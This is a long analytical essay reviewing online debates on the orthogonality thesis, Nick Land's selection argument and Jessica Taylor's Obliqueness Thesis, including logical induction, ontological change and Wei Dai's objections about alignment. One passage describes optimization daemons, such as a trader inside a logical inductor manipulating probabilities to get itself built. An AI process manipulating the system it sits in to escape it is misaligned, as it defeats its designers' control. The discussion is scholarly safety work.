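He deserves credit for naming these, and researchers could test the first three in some form. But an AI system abandoning its training target would not show that Land is right, because Taylor also expects goals to change. The evidence would favor Land over Taylor only if systems with different starting points came to value the same thing.

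### Could simple replicators win?

One commenter argued that selection counts against Land's conclusion. Thinking consumes negentropy (roughly, the usable energy and order any activity needs), so selection disfavors detailed models of the world, long deliberation and more intelligence than is needed. This may help explain why evolution took so long to produce humans. Greater intelligence has sometimes opened up new resources, but these may run out. Once resources are fixed and technology is mature, the most competitive arrangement of matter often won't be the smartest. The commenter imagined "locusts", space probes with just enough intelligence to copy themselves and consume what they find. People who think that whatever wins must be good would then have to accept that the locusts are good or give up that view.

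Another commenter gave the example of ants, which do well because they are closely adapted to their environments. Software agents could copy themselves far more easily and take useful mechanisms from their competitors, so huge numbers of simple ones might defeat a few very intelligent ones. lumpenspace replied that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future. If they were, he wrote, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

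Others answered that intelligence also brings in resources. One participant argued that the species that thinks most on Earth has obtained most of the resources available locally, so the burden of proof is on those who expect simpler agents to win. Another expected an ecosystem with many levels of intelligence, arguing that in a space war more probes would not make up for bad strategy, so the winning side would use several kinds of minds, including very intelligent ones. lumpenspace added that intelligence is the capacity to think at length when this helps, rather than a habit of always doing so.

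These replies make it doubtful that locusts would win everywhere, but the winners might still value intelligence only as a means. The objection is particularly awkward for Land because it relies on the same selection process as his own argument.

### Does selection settle final goals?

Another commenter did not think selection is always the main influence on final goals. It may not have enough time, or other powerful agents may interfere, such as a developer that chooses which systems to keep.

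lumpenspace's answer is that the Omohundro drives become final goals under open-ended selection. He had avoided that name for them because he thinks it already assumes that they serve some other purpose. In his view the distinction between instrumental and final goals "breaks down at the limit". This would explain why the winners value intelligence itself, but it is the very point in dispute. If two agents behave in the same way until they win, selection has no way to favor the one that values intelligence for its own sake. lumpenspace needs the compute penalty to make their behavior differ.

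Taylor described a position between Land's and Bostrom's that a MIRI theorist could accept. In this view, early advanced AI systems would probably lose their original goals, become more intelligent, and only later settle on a final goal. A simple part of the system would not necessarily choose that goal. Taylor called this a partial agreement with Land. A goal as crude as paperclips becomes less likely, but different systems could still settle on different final goals.

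### Does anyone hold the view he attacks?

Several readers thought lumpenspace was arguing against views no one held. One pointed out that the difficulty of preserving goals through changes in ontology and self-modification is a central reason many people on LessWrong think alignment is hard. Another argued that both of Yudkowsky's forms of the orthogonality thesis are about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design in a universe without competitors. This reader called the claim that every goal is equally likely to come out of competition "trivially false" and did not think the thesis implied it.

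In Taylor's experience, people do use the thesis the way lumpenspace criticizes. She said that when someone suggests an AI would adopt a complex and interesting goal, others often reply "but orthogonality thesis!", although weak orthogonality doesn't justify that objection. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes the same complaint. lumpenspace cited a poll from the Effective Altruism Forum in which 14 of 16 respondents thought the thesis implies no relationship, or an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. Sixteen people are too few to show how common this reading is.

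lumpenspace restated the view he was arguing against as the claim that there is a significant risk that a superintelligence would keep pursuing a valueless goal. One of his critics endorsed that claim, which is the clearest evidence that he has real opponents. But the restated claim is weaker than the one in the essay, which is that people should expect this outcome. Another commenter noticed that lumpenspace moved between saying that such a machine should not be expected and saying that it could not exist. His argument from selection supports only the first, and even if he is right about what usually happens, a significant risk could remain.

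Taylor told lumpenspace that they agreed on the basic idea that intelligent agents tend to have different goals from unintelligent ones. Another participant objected that this was not the main question, because Land makes a much more specific claim about which goals win. Taylor did not commit to that claim elsewhere in the discussion. She said she did not know how far humans, aliens and AI systems would agree after reflection, and called this a statistical question that weak orthogonality does not answer.

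## The Obliqueness Thesis and the replies to it

In the comments under Taylor's review, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had done research with her at MIRI, complained that only two positions get much discussion. One is that people must preserve their values exactly as they are. The other is that this is confused, so people should do whatever makes them more intelligent. When their picture of the world turns out to be wrong, people in the first camp try to translate everything back into the old terms, while those in the second give up and go with whatever works. Benson-Tilsen thought both camps avoid the work of choosing what to become.

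Taylor answered that this was what she had meant by calling "orthogonal" and "diagonal" both wrong. Benson-Tilsen thought "obliqueness thesis" a reasonable slogan for her view. She credits him with the name and used it as the title of the essay she posted three days after the review. She wanted a shorter case that did not depend on Land, because the review was very long and its remarks about orthogonality relied on the rest of *Xenosystems*. She still credits Land with inspiring much of the essay.

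### What the thesis denies

The Obliqueness Thesis is that strong orthogonality and diagonality are both false, and that agents do not tend to divide neatly into beliefs that converge as intelligence grows and values that stay fixed. Without the second claim, a defender of orthogonality could agree that smarter agents think differently but attribute all of the change to their beliefs. Taylor thinks some parts of an agent change with intelligence without converging, and are hard to classify as either beliefs or values.

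Taylor says little against diagonality because she expects few readers to accept it. Her main reason for rejecting it is that consistency leaves some parameters free. One commenter pointed out that consistency is a minimal requirement, so there could be other limits on what a rational agent can want. Taylor replied that paperclip maximizers seem possible, though she wasn't sure how distant parts of one would stay coordinated. She added that anyone making a claim as strong as diagonality should justify it.

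Against strong orthogonality, she repeats her argument that the consistency of an agent's preferences depends on its intelligence. She also restates the thesis in terms of the length of the computer code needed to specify an agent:

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant

Taylor argues that this fails when a goal can reuse parts of the mind that pursues it. If a mind already contains the concepts a goal requires, the two together take less code than they would separately. Some combinations of mind and goal are therefore more natural than others, and more likely to arise if simpler programs are.

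This is a good argument against expecting every goal to be equally common. But Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis is that giving an intelligent agent a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself, and reuse only makes some combinations of goals and intelligence easier. To refute him, Taylor needs to show that some goals are harder to combine with intelligence than their own difficulty explains.

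### Trading beliefs for values

Taylor's argument from belief/value duality starts from the fact that different beliefs and values can produce the same choices. Suppose two people are deciding whether to take an umbrella. The first thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. The second thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather but cares half as much as the first about what happens in the rain, so both make the same choice.

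| | Rain | Dry | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First person:** probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Umbrella | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| **Second person:** probability | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| Umbrella | 3 | 4 | 10/3 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 8 | 8/3 |

Both people take the umbrella, because the second person's expected values are two thirds of the first person's, and multiplying every option's value by the same positive number cannot change which option is best.

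Taylor proves this for any statement e about the world. Let e(w) be 1 in worlds where the statement is true and 0 elsewhere. She doubles the weight of the worlds where it is true, then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

P′(w) = P(w)(1 + e(w)) / Z

U′ = U / (1 + e(w))

Multiplying probability by utility cancels the factor 1 + e(w) and leaves the old expected value divided by Z. In the umbrella example, Z is 3/2, so the new expected value is two thirds of the old one.

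Her second formula has a gap. She defines the new utility as a function of the outcome alone, but it also depends on the world. Suppose someone cares only about staying dry, which they can do with an umbrella in the rain or without one in the sun. If both count as the same outcome, they must have the same utility, so it is impossible to halve the utility of the first without also halving that of the second. The proof works if the description of each outcome includes the weather.

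Decision theorists disagree about whether to allow this. Abram Demski discusses a more general version in *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex*, a post that a commenter pointed out to Taylor. Demski represents each event by two coordinates, its probability and its probability multiplied by its expected utility. Rotating all the points together changes the probabilities and utilities but not the preferences. In his example, an agent chooses between a left and a right path without knowing which of two worlds it is in. After the rotation, going left looks like evidence about which world it is in, which Demski accepts is odd. He notes that the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage rule out such rotations, but he considers this cheating. One skeptical reader preferred to define probability first, from consistency conditions on beliefs alone, which keeps it separate from utility.

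Taylor argues that strong orthogonality is implausible for beliefs, so if beliefs and values are interchangeable, it is implausible for values too. She rightly considers this weaker than her argument about consistency. A programmer could have written an agent's beliefs and values in separate files, even if an observer cannot tell them apart. The fixed part of an agent could also be its utilities and initial probabilities, while everything it learns from evidence changes. Taylor doubts that real agents divide even this way, mainly because of how they reason about mathematics.

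### Beliefs that evidence never settles

An agent with limited computing power has to guess whether mathematical statements are true when it has not yet proved or disproved them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which Taylor co-authored, describes an algorithm for making such guesses and improving them over time. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular late digit is 7.

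*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains logical induction as a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. If the price is 50 cents, the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 50% and will buy or sell at that price. Roughly, the market is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In the algorithm, a growing number of programs place the bets and a theorem prover settles them. The algorithm would take far too much computing power to use in practice, but Taylor considers it one of the best theoretical models of bounded rationality.

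Some statements are undecidable, so the theorem prover never settles them. Taylor argues that logical inductors can end up with different probabilities for these statements, which is evidence against convergence. But the probabilities can still change as more is proved. Suppose A and B are both undecidable, and their shares cost 70 cents and 40 cents. Someone then proves that if A is true, B must be true as well. A trader can now sell a share of A, buy a share of B and keep 30 cents. If A is true, the share of B covers the dollar the trader owes, and if A is false, the trader owes nothing. To remove this free profit, prices must move until B costs at least as much as A. For example, both could cost 40 cents, or both could cost 70 cents. Taylor uses "oblique" to describe this kind of case, where a proof forces prices to change but doesn't determine the new prices.

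Designers would also find it hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable, so they cannot list the free beliefs and set them permanently. MIRI researchers tried and failed to find a Bayesian system with the same properties as logical induction. Taylor thinks success would have made it more plausible that designers could specify a fixed starting point for logical beliefs.

To apply this to goals, she imagines adding a symbol for utility to the mathematical language that the inductor reasons about. Over time the inductor would make its judgments about the utility of different outcomes more consistent, which would change what the symbol means in practice. But this depends on leaving the symbol partly undefined. If a programmer defines utility as the number of paperclips, the inductor can revise its estimate of how many paperclips a plan will produce, but its goal stays the same.

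Taylor also answers that even if an agent's values were fixed, its beliefs about undecidable matters would not converge on human judgments. Two agents with the same values could then act differently, so people who wanted an AI to act as they would on reflection would also have to align some of its beliefs.

### Is undecidability just intractability?

One commenter thought Yudkowsky's wording already covers undecidable statements, because strong orthogonality makes an exception for the computational tractability of a goal. If achieving a goal depends on an undecidable statement, the goal is intractable too. The commenter added that people can have evidence without proof, so even if someone proved that a famous open question in computer science was undecidable, most researchers would still favor one answer and act on it.

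Taylor replied that the commenter seemed to assume that either strong orthogonality or diagonality must be true, while she rejects both. The commenter conceded having misread that part of her argument, but the point about tractability remains. Arbital's exception covers only the problem of finding external actions that achieve the goal, so it includes undecidable questions about which plan makes the most paperclips. Evidence against Yudkowsky would have to show a special difficulty in continuing to want paperclips, which logical induction alone does not do.

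Another reader asked why a goal has to be tractable, since people often want things they have no idea how to get. Taylor agreed that Yudkowsky's framing might be too narrow. She meant that animals with very simple brains are unlikely to have the values of social animals, and that animals that cannot do mathematics will not find it beautiful. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, thought a similar point "kills the orthogonality thesis stone-dead", because some goals do not fit into very simple models of the world. This argument rules out some combinations of complex goals and low intelligence, but it does not rule out a very intelligent machine with a simple goal.

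### When the world turns out to be different

Taylor's argument from ontological change is a better candidate for the special difficulty. She compares an ontology to a database schema, which determines what kinds of entries there can be. A utility function assigns values to things in the schema. As an agent learns more, it replaces the schema, and its old utility function may no longer apply to anything.

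Humans evolved desires for food, social acceptance and things that tended to lead to reproduction before they knew any modern physics. Taylor notes that people who learn physics sometimes feel a kind of vertigo and wonder whether free will or morality is real. Physics still has gaps, such as how quantum mechanics fits with relativity, so it is likely to change further.

The usual proposal is to translate each state of the new ontology into a state of the old one and then apply the old utility function. If f is the translation, the new utility function is:

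U_new(s) = U_old(f(s))

This works well when the new theory only adds detail. Someone who wants a room at 20°C can keep that goal after learning that temperature comes from the motion of molecules. But suppose someone wants bells on two distant spaceships to ring at the same moment. In relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether the bells rang simultaneously, and no observer's answer is uniquely correct. The person has to choose whose clock to use, because the original goal doesn't determine it.

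Taylor calls such mismatches "warps". One could try to choose the translation with the least warping, but she argues that choosing how to measure warping is more like a preference than something rationality could determine. MIRI researchers had proposed solutions in a paper on ontological crises, but she found them unsatisfying, and after working on the problem for some time she was not convinced that a good solution exists. She concludes that intelligence affects an agent's utility function through its ontology. This contradicts strong orthogonality, and perhaps weak orthogonality too, if some values cannot fit any realistic ontology. She suggests that paperclips seem most natural as a goal at around human intelligence and less natural above it.

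The argument is strongest for complicated human values, which refer to things such as persons, freedom and consent. It is weaker for paperclips, because a machine could decide borderline cases by any rule. Taylor shows that the machine would have to make choices its original goal did not settle, but not that making them would leave it less intelligent, or that it would stop making anything recognizable as paperclips.

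### The aliens who pay for paperclips

Taylor broadly accepts Yudkowsky's argument that people could plan well for an alien who paid them to make paperclips, but thinks it supports her own view. Yudkowsky finds it awkward to ask readers to imagine wanting paperclips for their own sake, so he asks them to imagine a strange belief instead, that paperclips will bring enormous wealth. This replaces a change in values with a change in beliefs, as the duality describes. Taylor prefers to imagine the payment in the far future, perhaps in another universe, because a belief that has no effect until then works more like a final goal.

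She then says that if people in this position became more intelligent, they would change their minds about which aliens were honest, which could afford to pay and what the aliens would accept as a paperclip. Their answers would depend on the assumptions they started with, and thinking would revise those assumptions without making everyone agree.

This is a fair description of people working for aliens, but it fits a machine that simply wants paperclips less well. Unlike those people, the machine has no employer to learn about or suspect of dishonesty. It still has to decide what counts as a paperclip, which brings the argument back to ontology.

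Taylor doesn't think Yudkowsky's other arguments count against her. In her view, the huge number of possible minds is evidence that many different goals are possible, but not of how often intelligent agents will have them. She agrees that agents have a reason to keep their goals stable, since a logical inductor that changed its mind too often about undecidable statements would lose money to traders.

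### Three shorter arguments

Taylor returns to optimization daemons, processes that can take over a badly designed agent. In one example, a trader inside a logical inductor manipulates the market's probabilities to get itself built in the real world. She argues that simple designs with separate beliefs and values tend to fail this way as computing power grows, so any design that works will probably look quite different. A commenter was confident that people could design an "immune system" against daemons. Neither had a working design to cite, and the failure of simple designs does not rule out a better one.

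Taylor also argues that intelligent agents notice symmetries between things they value. For example, people who have thought hard about ethics are more likely to accept that a perfect computer copy of a person would be conscious, or that torturing one person could be better than putting specks of dust in the eyes of an enormous number of people. Taylor does not endorse these views here, but she finds it hard to explain such shifts as new information applied to unchanged values. Selection may explain part of the pattern, since people drawn to abstract principles may be more likely to spend time on these questions.

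She also argues that human brains have no clear boundary between beliefs and values. An apparent store of values may have absorbed facts from experience, and the language people use to discuss their values can change how they act. People can also switch between calling selfishness and altruism their final goal without changing their behavior much. Taylor acknowledges that this argument is about humans and that a superintelligence might still keep beliefs and values separate. The argument matters more for plans to read a finished set of human values out of the brain and give it to a machine.

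### How oblique?

Taylor guessed that the angle between intelligence and values is about 3 degrees, where 0 would be diagonal and 90 orthogonal. She called this very rough and said it was unclear what question she was answering. One commenter guessed 60 degrees and argued that none of her arguments refutes weak orthogonality, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent could in principle acquire any coherent utility function over a realistic ontology by some path of learning. The commenter thought that no one is currently anywhere near able to say how often different ways of building agents would lead to each final goal.

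The commenter seems right about weak orthogonality. Taylor raises doubts about it in places, but her evidence is mostly about what tends to happen, which is why she considers strong orthogonality more useful for forecasting. The two guesses have no agreed unit, so nobody can test them, but they show how widely people who accept some obliqueness can differ. At 3 degrees, Taylor is much closer to Land, and to the later argument of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, than the name of her thesis suggests, since it implies a position halfway between the two. Her arguments don't explain why the number should be that low.

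Another reader offered a possible reason. An agent has to survive while it becomes more complex, so it may need values that support its own growth, which would rule out others. On this view, a paperclip maximizer could exist only as a defective offshoot of something fitter, which would then have a reason to fight it. Taylor thought evolution had probably given animals a drive to develop more complex minds, and that such a drive would be easier to build in as a final goal than to derive from other goals, though a human engineer does not have to copy evolution.

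### Wei Dai on whether alignment still matters

Taylor compares influencing the far future to steering a boat in a current, where it is unproductive either to ignore the current or to drift with it. She argues that people who want a large influence on the far future will have to accept some of the changes in values that come with greater intelligence.

Wei Dai, who had written about ontological crises in humans, asked what practical difference this makes. Dai argued that if superintelligences can end up with different values, and only some of these are close to what human values are or should be, then alignment seems as important as ever. Dai added that Yudkowsky had recognized similar complications early on. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, was that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Dai therefore thought Taylor's view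 was closer in practice to Yudkowsky's than to Land's.

Taylor disagreed because she thought people have less influence over the result than Yudkowsky assumes, and that whatever they do influence would be a translation of their values, different from the original. She thought his proposal assumed that extrapolating values into a new ontology is easy. She did not consider aligning superintelligence with human values a priority and did not call for a global shutdown of AI development. She opposed AI regulation "on the margin", though she said she had no full argument for this. She recommended thinking about modest increases in intelligence, including how people can use neural networks to think better and improve their lives, and trying to limit unwanted changes in values along the way.

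Dai asked if Taylor meant that people's real values are their current ones, and that no superintelligence could share them. She said this was close. She thinks a superintelligence cannot be aligned with existing human values because those values are not about the world as a superintelligence would understand it. People can still have preferences that bear indirectly on superintelligence, especially about the next small step.

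"Impossible" is stronger than Taylor's arguments support. They show that there may be no single correct translation of human values, but some translations could be much better than others by the standards people have now. People who want their children to survive can prefer a future in which they do without having a theory of quantum gravity. Taylor's own essay is more cautious, since she writes that she would change her mind if someone found a satisfactory solution to ontological change.

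Dai similarly objected that there might be a general method for moving from any ontology to another, and that Taylor's failure to find one was very weak evidence that none exists. Because Dai was uncertain about many of the philosophical questions, Dai wanted some legitimate and trustworthy group to "grab hold of the whole future", in case that turned out to be important. Dai did not want to hold that power personally, and thought pausing AI or preserving the status quo might also keep options open.

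Taylor replied that trying to control the whole future is not a safe default. She imagined communists who believed capitalism was likely to destroy human value and so saw global communism as the cautious choice. She also warned against reasoning from stakes so large that even a small chance of being right seems to justify almost anything. She preferred to state a claim that others could refute and work on the assumption that it was true. Someone could refute hers, she said, by designing an agent that has separate beliefs and values and that daemons could not take over.

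Another participant thought that people who tried to keep humanity in control, without putting themselves or their friends in charge, had a good track record. Someone else asked, "What track record?" Taylor answered that the industrial progress the participant had in mind was an attempt to shape only part of the future, over a human timescale.

Her warning is strongest against Dai's trustworthy group, because someone would have to choose its members and stop them from abusing their power. It is weaker against a pause, which gives nobody control of the whole future and would leave time to find out whether the translation problem can be solved. Assuming one's theory is true is a good way to do research, but it is riskier as a policy if the mistake would be permanent.
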